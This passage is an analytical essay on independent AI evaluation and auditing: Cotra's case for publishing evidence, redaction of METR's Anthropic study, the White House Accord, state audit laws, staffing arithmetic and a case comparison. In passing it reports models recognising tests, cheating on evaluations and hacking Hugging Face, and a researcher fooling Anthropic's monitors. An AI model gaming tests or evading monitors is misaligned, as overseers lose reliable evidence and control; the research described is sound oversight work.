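Six weeks before METR published the study, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that people were asking evaluators to do the wrong job first. Much of the discussion that autumn was about having them verify companies' safety claims, or their promises to slow down. Cotra considers verification valuable but premature. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

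1. The science of how people might lose control of AI is at an early stage. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them.
2. Companies' claims about this risk are too general for anyone to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.
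3. Reducing the risk to an acceptable level for good will probably require technical standards that apply to the whole industry, including internationally.
4. To develop such standards, people first need to know how large the risk is, what companies are doing about it and how well that works.
5. Outside investigators can help provide this knowledge if they form hypotheses, look for many kinds of evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

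She concludes that the greatest need is for new evidence, and that verifying existing claims should come second.

Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence as well as the conclusions. Companies find it hard to share details privately with competitors, so they learn about each other's methods mostly from public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress, can help set standards. And the public can judge whether an evaluator did a good job, which makes it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

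The premise that the science is immature is the best supported. METR had found that models recognised when they were being tested, that cheating could make a time horizon almost meaningless, and that one of Anthropic's safety claims rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Cotra is also right that an evaluator who only checks a company's claims may never look at a danger the company left out.

The premise about vague claims is too broad. For example, Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled its rate of progress was specific enough for METR to check. Checking a vague claim can also be useful. When METR reviewed the employee survey, it told Anthropic how to make its next claim more precise. If nobody tried to verify vague claims, companies would have less reason to improve them.

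Evaluators can also verify whether companies are keeping their agreements, which published research on AI risk can't do. Suppose two companies each agree to use 20% less computing power for training if the other does the same. Each needs to know whether its rival is complying. An evaluator could examine both companies' private records and publish only whether each had kept its promise.

That example also shows why secrecy harms verification less than it harms Cotra's proposal. A verifier can publish a useful yes or no without publishing the records behind it, but an investigation meant to let readers reach their own conclusions loses much of its purpose when a company removes the evidence.

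### What redaction does to the argument

The study of Anthropic was a hard test for Cotra's proposal. It produced much new evidence about an important question, as she had recommended, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra had not worked on the study or seen the full version, and when she wrote about it the next day, she had to tell readers that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration "have been redacted".

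The missing details reduced all three of the benefits she named. Competitors couldn't learn from those details, as Anthropic said it intended. Outside scientists couldn't form their own view of the main question, and the public couldn't fully judge METR's work.

Missing evidence can change what a decision-maker does. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has doubled the pace of research, and would support a new law if that chance were above 50%. If the legislator can see the evidence and believes that a study like this is right 90% of the time, a positive finding raises the chance to 69%, which is enough to support the law. If the evidence is missing and the legislator believes the study is right only 70% of the time, the same finding raises the chance to 37%, which doesn't change the vote.

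METR's disclosure rules recover some of that trust. Under the risk assessment approach it published on 14 October, METR could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than the Frontier Risk Report, where METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant. Readers now know what kind of evidence is missing, but not whether they would have interpreted it as METR did, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

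Cotra had anticipated some of this difficulty and accepted that redactions and limited staff would make complete transparency impossible. She offered the Hugging Face report, which she co-wrote, as an example of how close an evaluator could get, and thought a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. This is fair as far as OpenAI's redactions go. But the investigators had read only a small part of the transcripts, so both they and their readers relied on AI summaries.

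The two studies suggest that her proposal works better for some subjects than for others. A company reveals few commercial secrets by letting outsiders describe how its agents misbehaved, even if the description is embarrassing. But details of how it trains better models are valuable to competitors, and publishing them could speed up the race that worries Cotra. An evaluator could therefore look for publishable evidence about misbehaviour and safeguards, and use confidential verification for questions about the pace of research.

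Some of the evidence could also reach decision-makers without becoming public. Mowshowitz supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full study. Legislators would then depend less on METR's judgement, although they would need their own experts to interpret the data.

### Access like an employee's

Confidential verification works only if the company can't stop it halfway. During METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. The split was a good candidate for verification because it was a specific quantity that the company could measure. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data, although Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected.

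An arrangement that Anthropic announced in October gives a METR team access similar to an employee's, which could reduce this problem. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators had to ask OpenAI for each set of data, and the first set contained less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually reviewed. People who can search a company's systems themselves can also notice problems that the company hasn't recognised. But Anthropic grants this access voluntarily and could end it.

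Working closely with a company for months can create conflicts of interest. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. These conflicts will probably become more common, because an embedded evaluator meets many potential colleagues.

A permanent team would also take a lot of staff time. If the six people on METR's new team at Anthropic worked there full-time for 48 weeks a year, they would use 288 staff-weeks, about ten times as much as the acceleration study and more than the biology trial. Similar teams at OpenAI, Google and Meta would bring the total to 24 people, more than two-thirds of the staff METR had in August.

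## Legally required audits and their claim on staff

Evaluators have so far worked inside AI companies only when the companies let them. Politicians in Washington and several states now want outside audits to become routine, which could make access more reliable but would also take up many of the same scarce people. As of December 2026, companies are hiring auditors under a voluntary agreement, and the first US legal requirement to undergo an audit begins in 2028.

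### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

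| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

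The deadlines don't specify what the auditor must check or when the audit must be finished. The auditor will most likely check the company's own safety controls, since most of the other commitments concern those. But the minimum standards for the controls aren't due until a month after the auditor starts. The board committee should meet by the same date, and METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so most boards will probably hold their first review before the audit is finished.

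The companies also choose their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this kind of gap a loophole and asked who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who qualifies, but the question is fair.

In October, Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It was also in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic describes its pledge as partnering with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which is broad enough to include unpaid work. OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. It is less clear whom the other four will use.

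A company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment but would not break any law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported when the companies signed that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

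### Laws and bills

Many of the proposed laws rely on independent verification organisations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe these as licensed, expert-led bodies that assess whether an AI system meets specific criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness. The US measures differ widely in what they require and how far they have got:

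| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large developers must undergo annual outside audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Organisations can earn official status as verifiers, but no company has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
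| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | Voluntary pilot with up to five verification organisations |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law since April 2026 | Study of whether such organisations would be useful |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Passed by the Senate only | Annual audits, plus risk evaluations about every four months |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Voluntary licence for verifiers |
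| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Assessments of large developers every six months |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year by federally licensed verifiers |

Illinois is the only state in the table that has a law that will require companies to undergo audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also publish summaries of their audits. But the audits measure companies against their own promises, so a company could make its audit easier to pass by promising less.

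The Massachusetts proposal is more demanding. According to Irwin's Transformer article *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026), evaluators would see models in advance and could question the companies. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the state Senate passed the proposal on 24 July as part of an economic development bill. The House version has no such provisions. Negotiators from both chambers have had the bill since 30 July, and it will lapse unless the chambers agree on a final version and pass it by 5 January 2027.

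The proposal has also divided the companies. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes Anthropic as disagreeing with other large technology firms over it, and Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that OpenAI has warned the proposal would cause confusion.

The federal FRONTIER AI Act would go beyond Illinois by having auditors judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough, but Irwin thinks it is unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are preparing another bill but have not released the text. Jacobs said the government would do some of the work while verification organisations built capacity.

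### Skills, supply and who should pay

Irwin mainly argues that there aren't enough people with the right skills for a system as demanding as the Massachusetts proposal, and that training them may take longer than many expect. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of those skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but didn't think it was impossible.

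Kalkar and colleagues list the skills an audit team needs, including adversarial testing, risk analysis, data analysis, running experiments, interviewing and knowledge of the setting where people use the system. Team members must also be able to explain their findings and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. Few people have all of these skills, but a team can combine them.

The existing pool of auditors is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff. Kalkar and colleagues worry that auditors and developers who share friends, careers and views about AI risk will overlook the same problems. They propose professional certificates and regular competence tests, some hidden in auditors' ordinary work, as in forensic laboratories. Nobody has yet agreed on criteria for certifying AI evaluators, so a certificate won't help a company choose an auditor by 31 December.

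They also want audits to cover both catastrophic risks and everyday uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Some of them belong to evaluation organisations that could benefit from this wider market. Broader audits would increase the total demand for auditors, but a team checking a hiring tool needs employment expertise more than the skills METR is short of.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a way of paying auditors that is meant to avoid repeating the failure of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Under the proposal, AI companies would have to pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose each auditor and pay for completed stages of work, whatever the auditor found. Companies could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest but couldn't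 pick a replacement. US companies already pay compulsory fees to support the body that oversees their financial auditors, and drug companies pay for government reviews of their products.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund that AI companies would set up through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund could start sooner because it needs no new law, but companies could stop paying into it. Neither proposal would work well if each company still chose its own auditor, because an auditor could attract business by being lenient even if the money came from a common fund.

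### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Its independence rules include a check on evaluators' employment and require an evaluator to disclose any ownership by a competitor of the company it is evaluating.

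Kalkar and colleagues endorse related guidance, apparently from the same standard. Under this guidance, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. The guidance also covers access to information about a system's intermediate states (what happens inside it before it produces an answer), and describes companies withholding information and giving evaluators very little time.

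*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the independence rules have serious gaps. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. A competitor could control an evaluator as long as the evaluator disclosed the ownership, and donors could have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A company could also influence an evaluator by threatening to withhold future access.

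The gap on job offers is a practical problem, as METR found at Anthropic. AEF-1 could require every evaluator to disclose such offers and have a colleague review the person's work, as METR did. But better rules for evaluators can't solve the problem of future access, because the companies control that access.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman also objects to the Forum's members. Many share funders and board members, and several of their leaders have worked for AI companies or for charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much of the research on AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that political opponents have attacked some evaluators over the same links. Shared funding is a good reason to have evaluators with different backers, though it doesn't show that a particular finding is wrong.

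Stricter rules that barred anyone who had recently worked for any AI company from auditing would make the shortage worse, because they would exclude many of the people who best understand how these companies operate. A former OpenAI researcher who is barred only from auditing OpenAI could still audit the other five companies.

### An illustration of the workload

Suppose that each of the six companies undergoes two audits a year and that each audit takes 28 staff-weeks, about as long as METR's study of Anthropic. The yearly total is:

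6 companies × 2 audits × 28 staff-weeks = 336 staff-weeks

If each person works 48 weeks a year, this requires seven full-time people. The Accord doesn't specify how often audits must happen or how thorough they must be, so the table shows the total under other assumptions.

| Illustrative arrangement for six companies | Staff-weeks a year | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|
| Two audits a year, 28 staff-weeks each | 336 | 7 |
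| Three risk evaluations of 28 staff-weeks and one compliance audit of 10 | 564 | About 12 |
| Two audits a year, each covering four subjects at 28 staff-weeks per subject | 1,344 | 28 |
| A permanent team of six inside each company | 1,728 | 36 |

Seven people would be a small number for the whole industry but a fifth of METR's August staff, and 36 would be slightly more than its entire staff. The first row is probably too low for a full audit, because METR used its 28 staff-weeks mainly to study how fast AI was accelerating research. An auditor who also had to cover biological misuse, security and misalignment would need staffing closer to the third row.

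A lighter audit, which checks only whether a company followed its own written procedures, could take much less time, and people with experience of ordinary security audits could do much of the work. The shortage is therefore most serious for audits that test whether the procedures are any good.

The Accord also creates competition for staff by requiring internal safety teams. If each company recruited five specialists from outside, the companies would need 30 people in total, over four times as many as the audits in the first row require.

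### Would auditing be a good use of a research group's staff?

A legal mandate could prevent companies from ending an inquiry when it becomes uncomfortable. Anthropic dropped one planned check during METR's study, but a company might not be able to do that in a compulsory audit. Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft EU rules that would let the European Commission examine model weights, the computers running a model and anything else the developer's own employees can access.

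However, a law that guarantees an auditor access doesn't necessarily guarantee it to METR. In Illinois, companies will commission their own audits, so a company that disliked one verdict could look for a different auditor the next year. Access would be much more secure if a public body assigned the auditors, as Kalkar and colleagues propose.

A mandate could also connect each finding to a decision. US cities adopted a change far more often when it fitted something staff already did, and an audit that a regulator has to consider would have a similar advantage over an unsolicited report. In the earlier release example, the stronger test was worth 1.64 when the company acted on 30% of warnings. If legal pressure raised that share to 80%, the same test would be worth 4.36.

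The existing measures give no reason to expect an increase that large. Illinois requires companies to publish summaries, which may embarrass them but leaves the response to others. Connecticut lets companies use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases, so it mainly rewards passing. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft federal bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Most findings that raise concern would not meet that threshold. Before committing staff to an audit programme, a research group should find out what happens after a bad result.

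Chris Painter suggests that clear regulation would draw more company employees into evaluation. This is plausible, because people may hesitate to leave a secure job for work that depends on a company's permission. But Painter has an interest in attracting recruits, and it is too early to test the claim because the Illinois audit requirement hasn't taken effect. Regulation also wouldn't compensate employees for shares they might have to give up to satisfy independence rules. Even if Painter is right, evaluators will still have to compete with companies' own safety teams for the same people.

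The main drawback for a research group would be having to give up some of its research. By the rough estimates given earlier, 336 staff-weeks is about as much as METR's developer trial, the biology trial and the four-company Frontier Risk Report took together. Audits also have fixed deadlines, so a group that fell behind would probably postpone its research first. Some audit work would help research, since auditors may see evidence that nobody else can, but they would learn less each time if they repeated the same checks every six months.

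The methods are also unsettled. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated cheating. A researcher can publish all the estimates and explain the problem, but an auditor deciding whether a model passes would need to choose one. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's releases at about two months, so an audit every six months would coincide with only about one release in three.

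Audits can begin before the science behind them is finished, as long as they limit what they claim. Auditors can already check whether a company monitors the AI agents it promised to monitor. Kalkar and colleagues would start with requirements that auditors can reliably test, add others as methods improve, and let auditors report that there is too little evidence for a conclusion. Without that last option, a company could benefit from withholding information.

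The problem of fees is easier to avoid. Seven auditors on METR's top advertised salary would cost about $3.5 million a year in wages, which METR could cover from donations instead of charging the companies. But METR would then be subsidising companies that could easily pay for their own audits, and its donors might prefer to fund research.

An auditor that charges fees comes to depend on its clients unless someone else assigns the work. An evaluator that refuses fees isn't fully independent either, because it still needs companies to grant it access. A pooled fund with assigned auditors would address both problems, but Illinois requires only that auditors be competent and financially independent of the companies.

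### Dividing the work

METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that its best-known tests at the time, of GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, were informal pilots and not audits. Its priority then was the science of evaluation, and it wanted to develop methods that governments, companies and other evaluators could use.

That division of labour is more practical now that other organisations are entering the field. Accenture is building an evaluation practice and, as a large consulting firm, can train more people than METR can. AVERI works on standards. Its founding proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), sets out four levels of assurance and argues that auditors need secure access to confidential information. According to MINT Research, a pilot involving AVERI and Google DeepMind allowed the evaluator to test a model without showing Google the test questions. This makes it harder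 for a company to prepare a model for a particular test.

New firms could carry out the regular audits while research groups designed the methods and repeated a random sample of the work. Suppose a research group repeated two of the 12 audits in the first illustration each year, at 28 staff-weeks each, and had two people working full-time on methods. The group would use 152 staff-weeks a year, or about three people instead of seven. If one firm did four of the 12 audits carelessly, the sample would have a 58% chance of including at least one of them.

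Repeating audits would also keep researchers in contact with evidence from inside the companies, which they need to design good methods. METR learned about the missing answer in Anthropic's employee survey by corresponding with the company, and a published summary would not have revealed it. The arrangement would need rules to stop the research group from favouring firms that used its own methods. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate body review the quality of audits, and that body could choose a sample of audits and hire the research group to repeat them.

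The new firms will need time to become competent, and they will recruit from the same small pool as everyone else. Research groups may therefore have to do some of the first demanding audits. They could include the new firms' staff on those teams and agree in advance when those firms will take over, so that the audits don't permanently occupy the groups' most experienced people.

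## What the cases show side by side

The table below compares the main cases by the staff time they took and the changes that followed. Evaluators rarely publish their staff time, so figures marked "est." are rough. The last column gives the best available evidence that the work caused the change.

| Case | Staff-weeks | Delay to publication | Intended user | Recorded change | Evidence of cause |
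|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 2 to 4 per new model (est.); unknown for building the benchmark | At least 1 to 2 weeks per model | Public, companies, governments | Forecasters revised their timelines | Stated by forecasters |
| METR's first developer trial | 50 (est.) | 1 month | People tracking the speed of AI research | No outside decision; METR used it in a later review | None found |
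| Active Site's biology trial | 200 | 6 months | AI companies | 26 of 65 forecasters lowered a risk estimate | Stated by forecasters |
| METR's two sabotage reviews | 9 for the second (est.) | 10 weeks, then 4 | Anthropic and readers of its reports | Anthropic revised both reports | Stated by METR |
| METR's May 2026 review on automated research | Unknown | 9 weeks | Anthropic and readers of its reports | Anthropic later used a threshold based on acceleration | Coincident in time |
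| UK red-teaming at OpenAI | 48 (est.) | Months, but OpenAI heard weekly | OpenAI | OpenAI changed products and retrained classifiers | Stated by OpenAI |
| Advice on gpt-oss | A few (est.) | 2 to 3 months after release | OpenAI | OpenAI adopted 11 of 22 recommendations | Stated by OpenAI |
| Apollo's warning on Claude Opus 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic | Anthropic released a later version instead | Coincident in time |
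| METR's five pre-release evaluations in 2026 | 30 (est.) | Up to 7 weeks | OpenAI, Anthropic, public | None found | None found |
| Red-teaming of agent monitoring | 3 at Anthropic, 6 at OpenAI | Unknown | The two companies | OpenAI widened its monitoring | Coincident in time |
| Frontier Risk Report | 78 (est.) | 9 weeks | Four companies, public | None found | None found |
| Hugging Face inquiry | 12 (est.) | 4 weeks | OpenAI, public | Senate testimony and a proposed liability law | Coincident in time |
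| Acceleration study at Anthropic | 28 | 1 week | Anthropic, public | Anthropic said it had met a threshold; forecasters moved dates | Coincident for Anthropic; stated by forecasters |

The next table covers who else could have done the work and how long the results stay useful.

| Case | Who else could have done it | Useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Epoch AI or another well-funded research group | About 4 months for the January 2026 tasks; longer for the trend |
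| Developer trial | University economists | Months for the 19% figure; longer for the finding about misjudgment |
| Biology trial | Few groups, since it needed a laboratory and unfiltered models | Less than a year |
| Reviews of Anthropic's reports | Anyone Anthropic let see the full reports | Until a much stronger model |
| UK red-teaming | Another specialist team with the same access | Until OpenAI changes the safeguard |
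| Advice on gpt-oss | SecureBio and Daniel Kang also advised | One release; longer for the improved tests |
| Apollo's warning | Another group that tests for deception | One version of one model |
| Pre-release evaluations | Other evaluators with early access | Until the next model, often about 2 months |
| Red-teaming of monitoring | Redwood, or others with internal access | Until the company changes its monitoring |
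| Frontier Risk Report | Nobody else had access to all four companies | Months |
| Hugging Face inquiry | Anyone OpenAI invited in | Long, as a record of the incident |
| Acceleration study | Anyone Anthropic gave the same data | Months |

METR did all or part of the work in eleven of the thirteen cases, if its researcher's part in the biology trial counts. This is partly because METR publishes so much about its work. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* explains that the institute can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. The patterns below may therefore describe METR better than they describe evaluators in general.

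Some of the estimates are probably too low. The 78 staff-weeks for the Frontier Risk Report leave out any negotiations before the assessment began, and Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, described the report as a "multi-month multi-stakeholder process".

### Problems a company could still fix

The clearest changes came when an evaluator gave findings to a named decision-maker before a deadline. In the UK red-teaming and the gpt-oss advice, outsiders told OpenAI about specific problems while it could still fix them, and OpenAI itself described what it changed.

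But METR's evaluations also reached a named company before a release, and there is no record of either company changing anything in response. The difference is probably in what the evaluators found. A red-teamer who finds a hole in a safeguard gives the company something to fix, while METR mostly asked whether a model was too capable and never gave an answer that warranted a delay.

A test that would have stopped a dangerous release was worth running even if the model turned out to be safe, so a record of changes will understate the value of such tests.

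It also matters whether a deadline is for a document or a release. METR's second sabotage review arrived in time for Anthropic to revise its report, but the model had already been public for weeks. An evaluator who meets only the document's deadline can influence the document, but perhaps not the release.

Companies also decide which fixes to publicise. If a company fixed 10 of 40 weaknesses and described only those 10, readers would think it had followed all the advice. The gpt-oss record is more trustworthy than most because OpenAI also listed the advice it declined and explained why.

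### Public measures and private decisions

Public measures appear to change many beliefs but few traceable decisions. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls the time horizon graph "the single most watched measure of AI progress", but the best evidence of its influence is a handful of revised forecasts.

This pattern comes partly from what people write down. Forecasters publish numbers with dates, so anyone can see when they change their minds and often why. Investors and government officials seldom explain which chart tipped a decision, so the time horizon may have influenced hundreds of decisions without leaving a record.

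It may also have influenced some readers badly, so an evaluator that counts readers as a benefit should subtract something for those who misread the chart.

The Hugging Face inquiry shows how hard it is to trace a public report's effects. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37-page account came out on the same day as the 91-page report from METR and Redwood. OpenAI's account also covered events before and after the attack. Five weeks later, Senator Josh Hawley used the hearing at which METR's president testified to promote a bill that would make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

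Hawley might have relied on either report, or on neither. His position put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, which suggests that he already felt strongly about the issue. The two reports' effects also can't be separated, because OpenAI's account drew partly on the outside inquiry, as Wijk and colleagues mention.

Painter testified to the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do. By that standard, the inquiry succeeded if the senators understood the incident better afterwards. Nobody tested whether they did, although asking their staff a few questions before and after the hearing would have taken little effort.

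### Work that depends on access

Other groups are less likely to do a project that requires access, so it can be the better choice even when it is worth much less. If a benchmark is worth 10 and another group has an 80% chance of producing it in time, the evaluator adds 2 by building it. If an internal investigation is worth 4 and another group has only a 10% chance of doing it, the evaluator adds 3.6 by doing it.

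The second table broadly supports this pattern, but in several rows the scarce resource is the company's permission. Anthropic could have given its data to another competent team, and OpenAI could have invited different investigators. METR was hard to replace partly because companies had already agreed to work with it.

Secrecy makes work hard to reassign, even within a single evaluator. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A colleague with the right skills therefore can't simply step in when a project falls behind, and an evaluator with 35 staff may have only three or four people it can use on a particular day.

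Gyges (2026) raises a more basic problem in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority there that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

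Companies do have authority over access, so the work that others would find hardest to replace is also the easiest for a company to end. This is a reason for an evaluator not to build its whole plan around one company's goodwill, but a weaker reason to refuse access, since refusing would leave outsiders knowing even less. The social ties are a reason to have a second evaluator with different ties.

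Evaluators need skill to make use of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also make the work easier to hand over, because a second team could run them and compare the results.

### Methods that later projects reused

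Work on methods mostly benefits other projects. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two methods that METR used to evaluate GPT-5. METR had an AI model read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped rule out deliberate underperformance and exposed many cases of cheating. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

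METR kept using both methods. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions for the first sabotage review that autumn, and it still uses automated monitors to look for cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), the GPT-5 evaluation inspired METR to assess risk across the whole industry, which led to the Frontier Risk Report. METR also published a dataset of AI behaviours that can spoil an evaluation, which the UK institute used to test how reliably different monitors detect those behaviours.

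Earlier experiments can also help researchers interpret later ones. METR had found that monitors are much better at catching hidden activity when they can read a model's reasoning and the model needs to reason to complete the task. Later, a METR researcher playing the part of an AI model disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. But METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Without the earlier finding, the exercise might have looked much more alarming.

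Most of this evidence comes from METR's reports to its supporters, which are unlikely to include much about methods that did not produce useful results. Methods also become less useful over time, as METR found with its developer trial and its time horizon tasks.

Still, the May review is strong evidence that earlier work can matter, because METR's verdict depended on measurements it already had. If a review is worth 6 without such measurements and 10 with them, measurements used in five reviews add 20 in total. Evaluators who only listed the decisions that changed would credit all of that value to the reviews.

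### Why small repairs look best

Ranking projects by the number of changes people can trace to them favours small repairs over larger effects spread across many people. The UK red-teaming and the gpt-oss advice would rank first by this measure. Together they took about 50 of the roughly 470 staff-weeks that can be counted from the first table.

If a good law would be worth 1,000, a public report that raises its chance of passing from 20% to 21% is worth 10, as much as ten repairs worth 1 each. But the report would probably add nothing to the evaluator's record, while each repair would add an entry because it has one owner who knows what changed and when.

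Better record-keeping wouldn't solve this, because the effect can't be seen in a single law even if it is real. To detect a change from 20% to 21% reliably with an ordinary experiment, researchers would need about 25,000 legislatures that received the report and another 25,000 that did not.

It is also tempting to claim too much influence, because an evaluator can say that almost anything it publishes changed a law's chance of passing by one percentage point, and nobody can disprove it. A sensible compromise is to set out in advance how the effect is supposed to happen and check the early steps. If a report is meant to influence a law, the evaluator can find out whether the people drafting the law read the report, understood it and changed their view of the facts. If none of them read it, the evaluator should sharply lower its estimate of the report's effect.

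### Dividing thirty people

An invented example shows how much the division of staff can matter. An evaluator has 30 people and four activities. The value of each activity is a weight multiplied by the square root of the number of people working on it, so quadrupling a team doubles its value. The weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1:

Total value = 4√a + 3√b + 2√c + √d, where a + b + c + d = 30

The best division is proportional to the squares of the weights, which gives 16, 9, 4 and 1. With this division, a little more staff time would add the same value in every activity, so moving people around gains nothing. The total is 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30.

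For each mistake, the last column below gives the number of staff who could produce the same value if the evaluator divided them in the best way.

| Division | People in each activity | Total value | Equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 16, 9, 4, 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Two highest weights swapped by mistake | 9, 16, 4, 1 | 29 | 28 |
| Equal | 7.5 each | 27.4 | 25 |
| Everyone on the activity with the highest weight | 30, 0, 0, 0 | 21.9 | 16 |
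| Order of weights completely reversed | 1, 4, 9, 16 | 20 | 13 |

Small errors in the weights do little harm. An evaluator that thought the last weight was 2 instead of 1 would still get a total of about 29.6. Mistaking the best activity for the second best wastes the equivalent of two people, which justifies some effort to avoid but not months of analysis. Reversing the whole order wastes more than half the staff.

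Putting everyone on the best activity is worse than dividing them equally. That activity has four times the weight of the lowest-weighted one, but the thirtieth person on it adds only about 0.37, while the first person on the lowest-weighted activity adds 1.

Now suppose the last activity produces nothing unless it has a minimum number of people. The evaluator can give it the minimum and divide everyone else among the other three in the best way, or drop it and divide all 30 among those three. The totals below allow people to split their time:

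| Minimum team | Value if staffed | Value if dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 29.91 | 29.50 |
| 4 people | 29.46 | 29.50 |
| 6 people | 28.83 | 29.50 |

With a minimum of four, the two options score almost the same. If the last weight were 1.1 instead of 1, staffing the activity would give 29.66 and become the better choice. An evaluator can't estimate weights that precisely, but it doesn't need to, because the wrong choice would be only slightly worse than the right one.

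Keeping one person on an activity that needs four would be a mistake. That person would produce nothing, and the total would be 29, less than under either of the better options. Some real projects have minimums like this. The biology trial needed four people and the Hugging Face inquiry needed three. One person working alone would probably have achieved much less than a quarter of what the trial did, or a third of what the inquiry did.

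The example treats staff as interchangeable, although secrecy and specialist skills often prevent them from moving between projects. It also assumes that no activity helps another, which the evidence on methods contradicts.

### How evaluators say they choose

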